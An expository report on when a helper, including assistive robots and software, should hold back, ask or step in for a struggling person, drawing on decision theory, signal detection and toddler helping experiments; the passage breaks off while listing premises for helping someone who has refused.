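# How an assistant should decide whether to help a struggling person

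## The choice facing anyone who sees another person struggle

People decide every day whether to help someone who hasn't asked for it, and engineers now have to make that decision in advance for robots and software that watch people work. A helper can usually see that a person is having trouble, but it is much harder to tell what the person would like done about it. For example, someone assembling a bookshelf may have tried three times to fit the same panel. The helper could be a friend, a child, a household robot, or an app using a phone camera. (This report uses "helper" for all of these and "assistant" only for a robot or a program.) The helper has a decent guess about where the panel should go and must decide whether to step in, ask first, or hold back.

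A person struggling to put up a shelf may just want it up, perhaps because guests arrive at six and the books are still in boxes. In that case, staying silent out of tact only wastes the person's time. The best thing a helper can do is remove the obstacle, by pointing out that the holes face the wrong way or by taking the other end and pushing.

The person may instead want to build the shelf alone, because they enjoy it or because they have a second shelf to build and want to manage that one without help. In that case, the same remark about the holes does harm that the helper can't undo, because the person can no longer work out the answer themselves. The helper should stay quiet, or at most make sure the person knows that help is available.

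Someone who pushes a panel against its slot three different ways may be testing the fit rather than stuck. The three attempts are failures only if the person expected each one to succeed. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) separates pragmatic actions, which bring someone physically closer to a goal, from epistemic actions, which people perform to uncover information that is hidden or hard to work out in the head. A Tetris player who slides a falling piece to the left and then back again ends up with it in the same column, but may have learned something worth more than the lost time.

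*TRAFA* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that warns people who are about to stack a block in the wrong order. The system counts placing the wrong block as an error, but not touching, gripping or moving it, because handling the parts is often normal problem-solving. A helper who steps in while someone is testing the fit is correcting a mistake the person hasn't made.

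These situations can look the same from across the room, but the people in them have different goals. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, treat goals as things a person pursues because completing them has value, such as setting the table or watering the plants. That value depends partly on what an onlooker can't observe (a cooked meal is worth more to someone who is hungry). Goals also vary in size, from picking up an apple to making breakfast. The person in a hurry and the person who wants to work alone share the small goal of getting the panel in, but their larger goals differ, since the first wants a finished shelf and the second wants to have built one. A helper who correctly identifies only the small goal will give the second person help they don't want.

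Since helpers can't observe goals directly, the most they can have is a set of probabilities, meaning degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that beliefs come in different strengths, which philosophers also call credences. To use made-up numbers, a helper might be 60 percent confident that the person wants the shelf up quickly, 25 percent that they want to do it alone, and 15 percent that they are testing the fit. These probabilities reflect what the helper knows, and the person presumably knows their own mind much better. A flatmate who has seen this person refuse help with every piece of furniture since they moved in should assign quite different probabilities, without either helper necessarily being mistaken. Estimating the probability of each of a person's possible goals from their behaviour is called goal inference.

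### What a helper can do

Anyone who sees another person struggle can hold back, ask what the person wants, or help. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a similar choice for LookOut, an email program that looked for messages about meetings. LookOut could wait, ask users about their intentions, or go ahead and open the calendar or draft an appointment.

Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) use four levels of rising initiative in *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants*. At "none", the assistant only responds to requests. At "notification", it tells the user that help is available, and the user may ignore it. At "suggestion", it proposes a particular solution for the user to accept or decline, and at "intervention", it carries out the solution and explains why. The researchers adapted these levels from older scales of machine autonomy,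 one of which has ten levels. For the bookshelf, seven options are about enough.

| Option | At the bookshelf | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The helper goes back to reading | Holding back |
| Keep watching | The helper waits to see how the fourth try goes | Holding back |
| Make help visibly available | The helper sits down nearby, or puts the right screwdriver within reach | Holding back |
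| Offer | "Want a hand with that?" | Asking |
| Ask a clarifying question | "Are you putting that in, or checking which way it goes?" | Asking |
| Do part of the task | The helper steadies the frame while the person fits the panel | Acting |
| Take over | The helper takes the panel and fits it | Acting |

From here on, this report refers to the seven by the three names in the right-hand column. The boundaries between the three are somewhat rough, especially for making help visibly available. LookOut kept an icon permanently in the corner of the screen. Users could have it show a red check mark whenever the program would otherwise have acted, and hovering over the icon brought up a summary of what it would have done. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) includes a robot that can approach a person, who can then make clear what help they want.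 Neither requires a reply, so both belong with holding back, although a robot approaching someone is a fairly conspicuous way to do it.

An offer lets the person decline help before anything happens. A clarifying question establishes only what the person is trying to do, and someone can confirm that they are fitting the top panel and still want no help with it. Even a polite question may be too much for someone balancing a panel on one knee. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of wearable assistants, warns that frequent requests for confirmation can interrupt the task. It recommends that clarification depend on how uncertain the assistant's interpretation is and what would follow from acting on it.

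Doing part of the task is useful when the helper is unsure. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. For example, if LookOut couldn't find a definite day and time in a message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Steadying the frame is similar in that there's little to undo if the helper has guessed wrong.

Holding back is also a choice with consequences. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026), on assistants for shops, includes "Hold" among five interventions and compares its forecast outcome with those of the other four. In Patel and Chernova's formal model, either the person or the robot can likewise choose a "no-op", which means doing nothing for one step. While the helper does nothing, the person at the bookshelf may find the right angle, or may lose patience and split the wood.

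### Two ways of getting it wrong

Someone who sees another person struggle can make the mistake of helping when the person doesn't want help, or of staying out when they do. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) call these errors false alarms and misses. They write that false alarms erode trust and add to the user's mental load, while misses lose the chance to help in time. In *Should I Help?*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati regard both as socially inappropriate. Their example is a robot in an elderly person's home, which can err by constantly interrupting the housework with unsolicited advice or by failing to offer help when the person needs it.

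The word "unsolicited" in that example can be misleading, because plenty of unsolicited help is welcome. Unsolicited help is help nobody requested, while unwanted help is help the person would have declined if asked beforehand. Someone holding a panel in place with both hands and a knee will be glad if a friend passes the screwdriver without being asked. Whether help is unwanted depends only on what the person would have said in advance, not on whether it was good for them. A builder who would have said no still received unwanted help, even if they later admit that the shelf came out straighter.

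A helper who goes by the number of failed tries can't avoid both errors, because people with different wishes can behave in the same way. Some people who would welcome a hand are ready for it after two tries, and others only after five. Among those who would rather carry on alone, some get the panel in on the third try and others are still happily working at it after eight. A helper who steps in after two tries will neglect hardly anyone who wants help, but will bother a great many people who don't. Waiting until the sixth try spares most of the people who prefer to work alone, but leaves a lot of others struggling who would have said yes.

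Psychologists describe this problem with signal detection theory, which concerns how people decide from noisy evidence whether something is there. The observer sets a criterion, which is the amount of evidence needed to say "yes". *Beyond detection rate* classes each "yes" as a hit or a false alarm, and each "no" as a miss or a correct rejection. Lowering the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms. Observers can shift the criterion to suit the payoffs, but their sensitivity, according to *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, depends on how much the evidence differs between when the thing is there and when it isn't. So changing how readily a helper steps in mostly swaps misses for false alarms, or the reverse. Reducing both takes better evidence, which at the bookshelf might mean noticing that the person has started swearing at the instructions, or just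 asking whether they need help.

Designers of assistants face the same trade-off. Mokhtar and colleagues point out that their system could warn people sooner if it treated reaching towards a wrong block as an error, but it would probably interrupt too often. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) describes the opposite problem, where training video assistants to speak less left them silent when they should have responded.

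Whether it is worse to miss someone who needs help or to offer help needlessly depends on the situation. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) argues that a miss can do more harm when tasks come one after another, since a person who gets no help at a bad moment may put in less effort and do worse on everything that follows. That seems right for someone who is losing patience with a dozen panels to go. A needless offer is probably worse for someone who bought a flat-pack shelf as a weekend project.

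### Putting a value on the outcomes

To compare the errors, a helper has to combine how likely each one is with how bad it would be. Expected utility is the standard way to do this. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of a choice is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is lower than the 5 from carrying it.

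If getting wet is instead worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and walking dry without it 8, then taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The walker should now leave the umbrella, even though the three outcomes rank in the same order as before. The same is true of helping. A helper who knows that unwanted help is worse than leaving a contented builder alone still needs some idea of how much worse it is. Horvitz's version for assistants has four outcomes (the program acts or doesn't, and the user has the goal in question or doesn't), and he uses their utilities to calculate the threshold probability above which acting is the better choice.

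The utilities in Horvitz's calculation are the user's. Human helpers normally count their own as well. Ramnauth and colleagues describe people weighing the time and effort of helping against the satisfaction and the prospect of a favour in return. They argue that a robot's gains and losses shouldn't be a primary factor in its decision. A friend with a bad back has a good reason not to lift the panel, but that reason has nothing to do with what the builder wants.

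### Who has studied the question

Much of the research on help concerns what Ramnauth and colleagues call formal settings, such as a nurse giving treatment or a lawyer giving advice. In these settings, everyone knows who the helper is, and the recipient usually acknowledges needing help. Research on informal settings, such as the bookshelf case, is more scattered.

Developmental psychologists study how helping begins, including in toddlers who help adults without being asked. Social psychologists have focused more on recipients, including why people avoid asking for help or dislike getting it. Educators have long debated whether a tutor should wait for a request. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) traces this question to how demanding it is to seek help: students often fail to ask when they need to, and some keep asking for hints until the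 answer appears. A helper therefore can't assume that someone who doesn't ask is fine, or that someone who does ask will benefit from help.

Decision theory provides a way to calculate expected utility. Researchers in human-computer interaction have applied it to software, with particular attention to timing and the downsides of interrupting someone. Artificial intelligence research contributes methods for inferring a person's goals, and formal models in which an assistant has to act without knowing exactly what the person wants.

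A robot's help can physically change a person's surroundings. Patel and Chernova judge that help against what would have happened without the robot. By that measure, a robot can be useful by making a goal easier to reach, by achieving something that would not otherwise get done, or by freeing the person's time for something else they value. It can also leave the person worse off than they would have been alone. For example, if the robot screws in a panel backwards, the panel has to come out before the person can put it in properly.

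## What toddlers do when they see someone fail

In their second year, when most can barely talk, children start helping people without being asked. They have had little time to learn manners, so psychologists study them to find out how much a helper has to understand before helping, and whether adults have to teach children to want to help.

Much of the later research builds on an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*. They tested 24 children aged 18 months, who watched a man they had only just met run into ten different problems. The problems were of four kinds: something was out of his reach, something blocked his way, his action had the wrong result, or he was using the wrong method. Here is one task of each kind:

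| Task | The man has a problem | Control version |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | He drops a marker by accident and can't reach it | He throws the marker on the floor on purpose |
| Cabinet | He wants to put magazines in a cabinet but bumps into its closed doors | He bumps into the doors while lifting the magazines on top of the cabinet |
| Books | A book slips off as he tries to add it to a stack | He puts the book down next to the stack |
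| Flap | A spoon falls through a small hole in a box, and he gropes for it without knowing about a flap in the side | He throws the spoon into the box on purpose |

Each child saw five of the ten tasks as problems and the other five as controls, so for every task the researchers could compare 12 children who saw the problem with 12 who saw the control. When the man had a problem, he looked only at the object for ten seconds. For the next ten he looked back and forth between the object and the child, and for the last ten he also said what was wrong ("My marker!"). He never asked for help, and he didn't praise or reward children who helped.

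In six of the ten tasks, children performed the helpful action significantly more often when the man had a problem than in the control. They handed him the marker, a paper ball and a clothes peg, put the fallen book on the stack, opened the cabinet, and got the spoon out through the flap. The difference was clearest for the paper ball and the peg. The other four tasks, which involved clips, a cap, a chair and a tool, showed no reliable difference. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once. They took about five seconds on average, and 84 percent of the helping came in the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at the child.

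"Toddlers help" is a fair summary of these results, but Hammond and Brownell (2018) point out in *Happily Unhelpful* that in more than half of the tasks, fewer than half of the children helped.

### What the controls show

Toddlers in the 2006 experiment responded to a failed goal, a mismatch between what a man was trying to do and what happened. The marker ended up on the floor in both versions, but children were more likely to pick it up when he had dropped it by accident than when he had thrown it there on purpose. They put the book on the stack when it had slipped off, but not when he seemed satisfied with where he had put it. Without such comparisons, a toddler who hands over a marker may just like fetching things from the floor. Older studies had found that young children join in with chores such as cleaning up, but as Warneken and Tomasello explain in *Varieties of altruism in children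 and chimpanzees* (2009), those studies had no controls that could separate helping from having fun.

Most toddlers have probably picked up a dropped peg before, so practice could explain why they help with that task. According to the Max Planck Society's *Baby's helping hands* (2006), Warneken invented the box with the flap to make that explanation less likely. To help with the box, a child had to use a different method from the one the man was trying.

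The controls leave one gap, because the man's behaviour changed along with his goal. He strained towards the marker when he wanted it and looked at it blankly when he didn't, so a child could do well on the marker task by learning that people with outstretched arms like to have things put in their hands.

Chimpanzees may have roughly that simpler skill. Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three human-raised chimpanzees aged between three and four and a half, with a familiar caretaker as the person in difficulty. Each chimpanzee had up to 13 chances to fetch an object the caretaker was reaching for. The three did so 5, 10 and 9 times, compared with 0, 3 and 0 times in the controls. They didn't reliably help with obstacles, wrong results or wrong methods, even after the researchers added two tasks that made the problem especially obvious. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched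 arm makes both the goal and the remedy easy to recognize. If they are right, a willing helper can still do nothing because it can't work out what the other is trying to do.

Human children also have to develop this understanding. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) found "striking limits" to what 14-month-olds understand about helping.

### Rewards and effort

If toddlers help in order to get something, a visible reward should make them help more. Warneken, Hare and colleagues tested this in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (2007), with 36 children aged 18 months and 36 chimpanzees from a sanctuary in Uganda. The children watched one adult snatch a pen from another who was writing a letter and leave it out of the writer's reach. The writer either reached for the pen or only looked at it, and either held up a toy cube as a reward or offered nothing. The chimpanzees saw a similar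 dispute over a stick, with banana as the reward.

Reaching increased helping in both species, and rewards made no difference. When the adult reached, 16 of 18 children and 12 of 18 chimpanzees helped at least once. The children needed less prompting. They gave 77 percent of their help before the adult addressed them, compared with 47 percent for the chimpanzees.

The researchers then made helping harder for those who had already helped. Children had to clamber over obstacles, and chimpanzees had to climb into a raceway 2.5 metres up. Both kept helping, but this time they fetched the object about as often whether or not the adult reached for it. The researchers think the children and chimpanzees had learned in the first experiment that the adult wanted the object. That is plausible, but fetching might also have become a game by then.

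In a third experiment, nine chimpanzees could release a chain that held a door shut for a second chimpanzee. When the second chimpanzee was trying to get through that door to food, they released the chain in 67 percent of the first two trials and 89 percent of the last two. When the food was behind a different door, the rate fell from 56 to 39 percent. So the chimpanzees got better at telling when their help would be useful, even though they got none of the food.

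Rewards can also reduce later helping. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello had 36 children help an adult five times each. A third of them got a toy cube every time, a third got thanks and praise, and a third got no response. The children then had nine more chances to help, with no reward or praise for anyone. To help, they had to leave a musical toy. Children who had received no response helped 89 percent of the time and those who had been praised helped 81 percent of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Those who had received cubes helped 53 percent of the time.

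Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, in which people who already like doing something do it less after being rewarded for it. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) found something similar in 96 older children, who were less willing to give things up to make shares equal after a material reward than after praise or no reward. *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (Zapata, 2024) repeated the helping experiment with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. This contradicts the earlier result only slightly, since only two of the rewarded toddlers had stopped completely.

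The 2008 experiment is weaker evidence about reluctant children, because another 18 toddlers never reached the second stage. Eight wouldn't leave their parent, five wandered about happily but never helped, and five helped fewer than five times. Warneken and Tomasello accept that rewards might do some good for children with little inclination to help.

The experiment is good evidence that toddlers don't help to get a reward, but it doesn't quite prove altruism, because it can't separate concern for the adult from enjoyment of the activity. In the classic demonstration of the overjustification effect, children who enjoyed drawing drew less after getting a reward for it. A toddler who fetched pens purely for fun could lose interest in the same way.

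### Accidents the adult hasn't noticed

In all the tasks so far, the adult at least looked at the object. Warneken (2013), in *Young children proactively remedy unnoticed accidents*, removed that cue. In the first of two experiments, an adult dropped something either on purpose or without noticing. Children, who were busy with something of their own, stepped in more often when the adult hadn't noticed, and this kind of helping increased between 21 and 31 months of age.

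*Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* (Aime, Broesch and colleagues, 2017) describes the second experiment, in which an adult knocked a can to the floor while tidying up and noticed it. She picked it up in front of some children and left it there in front of others. Later another can rolled off without her noticing as she carried on tidying, so children could tell whether to help only from what she had done with the first can. Among children who had seen her pick up the first can, 33 percent returned a fallen can at least once at 22 months, 50 percent at 25 months and 75 percent at 28 months.

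Aime and colleagues repeated the procedure with 19 children in villages on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu, where families grow their own food and have no electricity. A local woman played the adult. Ten children saw her pick up the first can, while the nine in the control heard her say she didn't need it. Five of the ten later helped with a can she hadn't noticed, and none of the nine did. When she dropped a crayon and visibly reached for it, eight of ten helped, compared with none of nine in the control. The sample is tiny, the children ranged from two to five years old, and those in the control were on average several months younger. Even so, the difference is in the same direction as in North America.

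These results partly answer the question left open by the outstretched arm. By the middle of their third year, many children can use what a person did a few minutes ago to judge what that person wants now. The flatmate who remembers every piece of furniture the builder refused help with does the same thing over a longer period.

Knudsen and Liszkowski (2013), in *One-year-olds warn others about negative action outcomes*, found that children of 12 and 18 months pointed out an unpleasant object hidden in an adult's way. They did so less often if the object was pleasant, or if the adult had watched someone put it there and so already knew.

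### Why toddlers help

Researchers disagree about why toddlers get up and fetch the marker. Some think children are born with a tendency to care whether other people get what they need. Others think children enjoy joining in with whatever adults are doing. Still others think adults encourage helping from so early on that it only looks spontaneous.

Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) made the most direct attempt to find evidence of concern, in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*. They measured the pupils of 36 two-year-olds, because pupils widen when a person becomes aroused. Each child saw an adult drop a can he was stacking or a crayon he was drawing with. A third of the children were free to pick it up. Parents held back the rest, and for half of those children another adult picked up the object.

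The children's pupils were about 11 percent wider than before when nobody helped, and 4 percent wider when either the child or the other adult helped. Hepach and colleagues argue that children who wanted credit for helping should have stayed aroused when someone else helped first. The children calmed down just as much as when they had helped, so they conclude that the children wanted the adult to get help, no matter who gave it.

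*Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation* (Pletti, Scheel and Paulus, 2017) argues that pupil size isn't strong enough evidence for that conclusion. Pupils also widen with attention, surprise and the effort of remembering something. A child might calm down because the chance to join in had passed, or because they only wanted to see the tower finished and someone had picked up the can.

Hepach, Vaish and colleagues (2016) later tried to settle part of this in *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need*, and concluded that children aim to meet the other person's need, not just to restore order. But Pletti and colleagues point out that only half of the 12 objects on the floor in that study were relevant to the adult's task. Children with wider pupils were quicker to pick something up, whether or not the adult needed it, and children kept collecting objects after they had handed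 over everything useful. Pletti and colleagues think this looks more like a game with the adult.

In another experiment, children believed they had spilled water on an adult's toy playground. They stayed more aroused if someone else handed over the towel before they could. Hepach and his co-authors attribute this to guilt. Pletti and colleagues reply that a child who cared only about the adult would have calmed down either way. They add that nobody had directly repeated the individual pupil findings. The pupil studies are good evidence that toddlers keep track of whether someone's problem has gone away, but much weaker evidence of why they mind.

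Warneken (2015), in *Precocious Prosociality*, says that toddlers help when their parents are out of the room, that children under five don't seem to care whether anyone is watching, and that they help other children as well as adults. This is a strong argument against the idea that they help to show off. It is a weaker argument against the idea that they help because they enjoy doing things with other people, since a child who hands someone a pen is still doing something with that person.

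Parents think young children enjoy helping. Hammond and Brownell asked 528 American parents of children aged one to four why their children helped, allowing them to choose more than one motive. Parents chose praise most often, followed by fun, spending time with the parent, being asked, caring about others and rewards. But they were guessing at their children's motives, and their affection may have influenced their answers. The survey also concerned chores at home, where a parent is usually present and often grateful.

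### Encouragement at home

Encouraging toddlers in the moment seems to have little effect on how much they help. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017) cite an experiment in which toddlers helped no more when a caregiver was present and urging them on, although they note that research on helping at home suggests otherwise. A single laboratory visit is a weak test, however, because by 18 months a child may already have heard "Can you bring me that?" several hundred times.

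Comparisons between cultures come closer to testing the effect of those months. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (2024), a review, notes that researchers have replicated the out-of-reach task, and that infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru help without a request or reward. How much they help varies without a clear pattern. Aime and colleagues mention one study in which two-year-olds in Canada helped more than those in Peru and India, and another in which Indian toddlers helped more than German ones.

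For *Helping Infants to Help*, Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026) observed mothers and their infants in rural Uganda, a Ugandan city and the north-east of England. They tested 273 infants at 16 months and 221 of them again at 22 months. Each mother had a few minutes to get her child to put a cup, a toy shovel and a sieve into a box. The researchers scored how insistent she was, and separately how much she asked, pleaded and explained. An experimenter also dropped cups and a bottle in front of the child and reached for them.

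Infants with more insistent mothers helped the experimenter more, at both ages and in all three places. Pleading and explaining, which nearly every British mother did, made no detectable difference among British infants. Rural Ugandan infants gave more unprompted help than the other two groups. British infants were best at doing what their mothers asked.

These are correlations, so insistence may not be the cause. Mothers may insist more with a child who usually does as they ask, and families that depend on children's work differ in many other ways. Vreden and colleagues cite earlier research in which over 85 percent of mothers in rural Uganda expected their 18-month-old to help in everyday life, compared with 35 percent in England. Warneken reports that Maya parents would have to work twice as much without their children's help, although most of that help comes from older children. *Early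 social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* (2024) describes young children around the world helping with adults' chores, both when asked and unasked.

Toddlers can help out of concern, for enjoyment and because they are encouraged to, all at the same time. Helping starts early and appears in many parts of the world, which suggests that children bring some inclination of their own. The Ugandan and British data suggest that family life affects how much they act on it. Neither factor probably explains helping by itself, and it is still unclear how much of the inclination is concern for the other person.

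### When help would be unwelcome

The adults in these experiments all wanted the help. The man reaching for the marker didn't care about getting it himself, and the adults stacking books weren't doing it for the challenge. In signal detection terms, the problem versions measure hits, and the controls measure only one kind of false alarm, helping when there is no problem to solve. The children who stayed quiet because the adult already knew about the unpleasant object were also holding back from someone who didn't need help.

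The person at the bookshelf who wants to work alone is a different case, because the problem is real and the help would work. A toddler who understood only that the panel should go in would have good reason to push it. None of the three explanations predicts restraint here either, since caring about the goal, enjoying the company and having an insistent mother are all reasons to join in.

To hold back, a child would have to consider what the help is worth to the recipient. Children show signs of something like this early on. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024) reports that 16-month-olds favour a character who helps someone with a harder task over one who helps with an easier task. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) reports somewhat inconclusive results on whether 12-month-olds see helping as making another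 person better off, then turns to older children. Three-year-olds will sometimes override a request that wouldn't serve its purpose, but they are still stepping in when they do this.

Toddlers' everyday helping suggests that they are ready to help well before they learn to hold back. *Beyond Behavior* (2020) cautions that a child who can help in a laboratory task won't necessarily be likely to help at home, and when children do help at home, they often create more work. About three quarters of the parents in Hammond and Brownell's survey said their child's help was at times unhelpful, and the figure was almost the same for four-year-olds as for one-year-olds. Hammond and Brownell also cite an older study in which parents dealt with the problem by doing chores while the children slept.

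## Needing help, wanting help and benefiting from help

Needing help, wanting help and benefiting from help are separate conditions, and a helper who is sure of one can still be wrong about the others. They are easy to confuse because a lot of everyday helping meets all three. The man who dropped his marker in front of toddlers, for example, couldn't reach it, would gladly have taken it from them, and was better off once he had it.

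A person needs help with a goal if they can't reach it alone, or if doing so would take a lot of time or effort or be very risky. They want help if they would accept it if offered. They benefit from help if it leaves them better off than they would have been without it, counting everything they care about.

Need is a matter of degree, because people can reach most goals alone with enough time and effort. The person at the bookshelf could probably fit the panel without help if they spent all night on it. Benefit depends on the person's immediate goal, but also on their time, their pride and anything they would have learned by struggling on. The table gives an example of each combination in which some of the three conditions hold and others don't.

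| Case | Needs help | Wants it | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiker with a broken ankle waves rescuers away out of embarrassment | Yes | No | Yes |
| A climber can't pass an overhang without a pull on the rope, but would rather fail than take one | Yes | No | No |
| Someone who is giving up smoking has no cigarettes and asks a friend for one | Yes | Yes | No |
| An expert in a hurry could fit the panel alone, but is glad of someone to hold it | No | Yes | Yes |
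| A parent folding laundry says yes to a toddler, who unfolds half of it | No | Yes | No |
| Someone turns down an electric screwdriver because they once used a bad one, and takes 20 minutes longer | No | No | Yes |

The hiker and the climber look much alike to a rescuer, since both are stuck and both refuse help. But a pull on the rope would stop the climber from doing the route unaided, which was the point of going, whereas the hiker just wants to get home without a fuss. Many of the parents in Hammond and Brownell's survey would recognize the laundry example, mothers more than fathers. A parent might say yes because they enjoy the company, and they benefit from that even though they get no useful help with the laundry.

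The hurried expert shows that help can be worth giving to someone who doesn't need it. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* defines helping as action that aims to lower another person's costs or raise their rewards, even when that person could have reached the goal alone.

### How early children tell the three apart

The classic toddler experiments can't separate needing from wanting, because the man either needed and wanted the marker or did neither. Paulus (2019), in *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*, varied how much the adults needed help but not how much they seemed to want it. In one task, two adults sat at xylophones and reached with the same longing expression for a fallen drumstick, but only one had spare drumsticks beside her.

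Across this and five similar tasks, 51 children aged about three and a half helped the adult in need 88 times and the other adult 62 times. Among 48 toddlers aged about a year and a half, the figures were 30 and 40, a difference that could be due to chance. Paulus concludes that helping becomes a response to need only gradually. But the evidence about the toddlers is thin, because only 20 of them helped at all. Paulus checked that they had looked at both adults, but they may not have understood that a woman with spare drumsticks didn't need help.

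A person's ability is another clue to whether they need help, and children seem to understand this before they act on it. In *Competence-based helping*, Sierksma and Shutts (2021) told 128 children aged four to eight about two other children who were supposedly in nearby rooms. One was good at an activity (puzzles for half of the participants, shooting balls into a hoop for the rest) and the other wasn't. Neither had asked for help, but participants could help either one by pushing a stiff lever as often as they liked. Older participants did more for the less able child, while those under five helped both equally. In two follow-ups with 48 four-year-olds, the children understood who needed more help and how to give it.

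A helper who judges need by ability can also be misled by prejudice, because having a low opinion of someone can feel the same as noticing that they need help. Sierksma and Shutts cite an earlier study in which children aged 10 to 12 gave more help with a word game to a child from another ethnic group if they thought that child was less smart.

Children also come to expect that people will sometimes manage alone. Kim, Sodian and Paulus (2014), in *Does he need help or can he help himself?*, showed six puppet stories to 51 children aged three and a half, four and a half or five and a half. In each story, one puppet failed at something simple, such as picking up a fallen clothespin, while another watched. They then asked the children how the story should continue. The youngest children mostly said the second puppet would help. The older children were about as likely to say the first puppet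 would solve the problem alone as to say the second would help. When explaining their answers, four-and-a-half-year-olds talked more about what the puppets could do than about what the puppets wanted, while the oldest children mentioned both.

The study only partly answers the question in its title, because the researchers never made one puppet more capable than another. Kim and colleagues suggest that the older children may have thought one more try would work, or may have been thinking of how much they like doing things themselves.

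Children have more trouble judging how much a person will benefit from help. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, three-year-olds could say which of two characters had helped a third by clearing a shorter path. But when they had to move one of two obstacles themselves, they didn't reliably choose the one that would save the character more effort.

### Ignoring a request

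People usually ask for what they want, but they can be mistaken about how to get it. Martin and Olson (2013), in *When Kids Know Better*, had an adult ask three-year-olds for things that wouldn't suit her purpose, such as a cup with a hole in it when she wanted to pour water. A working cup was within the child's reach. Nineteen children took part in the first study, according to BPS Research Digest (2013). They handed over the requested object 97.4 percent of the time if it worked, but only 31.6 percent if it didn't. Otherwise they gave her the working one, often explaining why.

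The children might have preferred things that work, so Martin and Olson ran a second study in which the adult wanted to throw the objects away. The children tended to give her whatever she asked for, broken or not. In a third study, the children gave her the cup with the hole if she wanted it to cut a circle out of play dough. They also warned her when she was about to use something unsuitable.

Psychologists call this paternalistic helping: overriding what someone asked for or wants, for their own good. The cup is a mild example because the adult presumably didn't know about the hole and would have asked for the other cup if she had. The children ignored her request in order to give her what she wanted.

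Older children expect others to do the same. Yang and Liberman (2025), in *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, read children aged 3 to 12 a story about someone who unknowingly asks for a broken cup. When the character wanted to drink from the cup, 48 of 71 children predicted that its owner would hand over an unbroken one instead, compared with 31 of 74 when the cup was only for holding a ball. In a second study, which used only the drinking version, 77 of 129 children expected the owner to give the unbroken cup when the two characters were classmates, compared with 45 of 120 when they were enemies. So children seem to know that people can withhold help by doing exactly what they're asked.

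Ignoring a request is harder to justify when the person already knows the facts. Martin, Lin and Olson (2016), in *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, had five-year-olds choose a snack for a child they saw on video, who was supposedly in another room. Girls saw a girl, and boys saw a boy called Benjamin, who asked for chocolate. For some participants, Benjamin's mother then reminded him that chocolate always made him sick, and he agreed. For others, she said he had been sick but didn't mention chocolate.

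| What the recipient asked for | Alternative | Chocolate makes them sick | Children who sent chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Fruit snacks | No | 15 of 20 |
| Chocolate | Fruit snacks | Yes | 5 of 20 |
| Chocolate | Carrots | No | 17 of 20 |
| Chocolate | Carrots | Yes | 15 of 20 |
| Carrots | Chocolate | No | 5 of 20 |

The children mostly overrode the request only when they could still send something the recipient would probably like. The last row shows that they weren't just sending what they would have chosen for themselves. They seem to have weighed what the recipient wanted against what would happen afterwards, although only four of the 15 who sent fruit snacks to prevent sickness mentioned it as a reason. Martin and colleagues add that the children may also have wanted to avoid blame for making someone ill.

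### When someone else could help

A person can need help without needing it from a particular helper. Plötner, Over and colleagues (2015), in *Young Children Show the Bystander Effect in Helping Situations*, had an adult spill coloured water in front of 60 five-year-olds, with paper towels out of her reach. A third of the children were alone with her, a third were with two other children who had been secretly told not to help, and a third were with two others who were fenced in by a cardboard wall.

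Of the 20 children who were alone with the adult, 19 brought her a towel, and so did 19 of the 20 whose companions couldn't get out. When the companions were free to help, only 11 of 20 children brought one. In that group, 74 percent still said that she had really needed help, but only 12 percent said it had been their job to give it, compared with about half in the other two groups.

A later study, *Should We Turn a Deaf Ear or Take Responsibility?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested 247 five-year-olds in three experiments and suggests that children consider what bystanders know and can do. The mere presence of bystanders made no significant difference. Children helped less when the bystanders knew about the problem, and least when they also seemed highly capable.

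Holding back is reasonable if someone better placed is about to step in. A flatmate who has built this bookshelf before is probably better able to help than a guest who hasn't. The children who waited for the others judged the adult's need correctly, but they were wrong about what would happen if they did nothing.

### Helping someone who has refused

The hiker with the broken ankle has said no, and rescuers may want to help anyway. The argument for doing so has four premises:

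1. The person would be better off with the help than without it.
2. The helper is in a good position to know this.
3. Making someone better off is a good reason to act, if it harms nobody else.
4. The person's refusal doesn't outweigh that reason.

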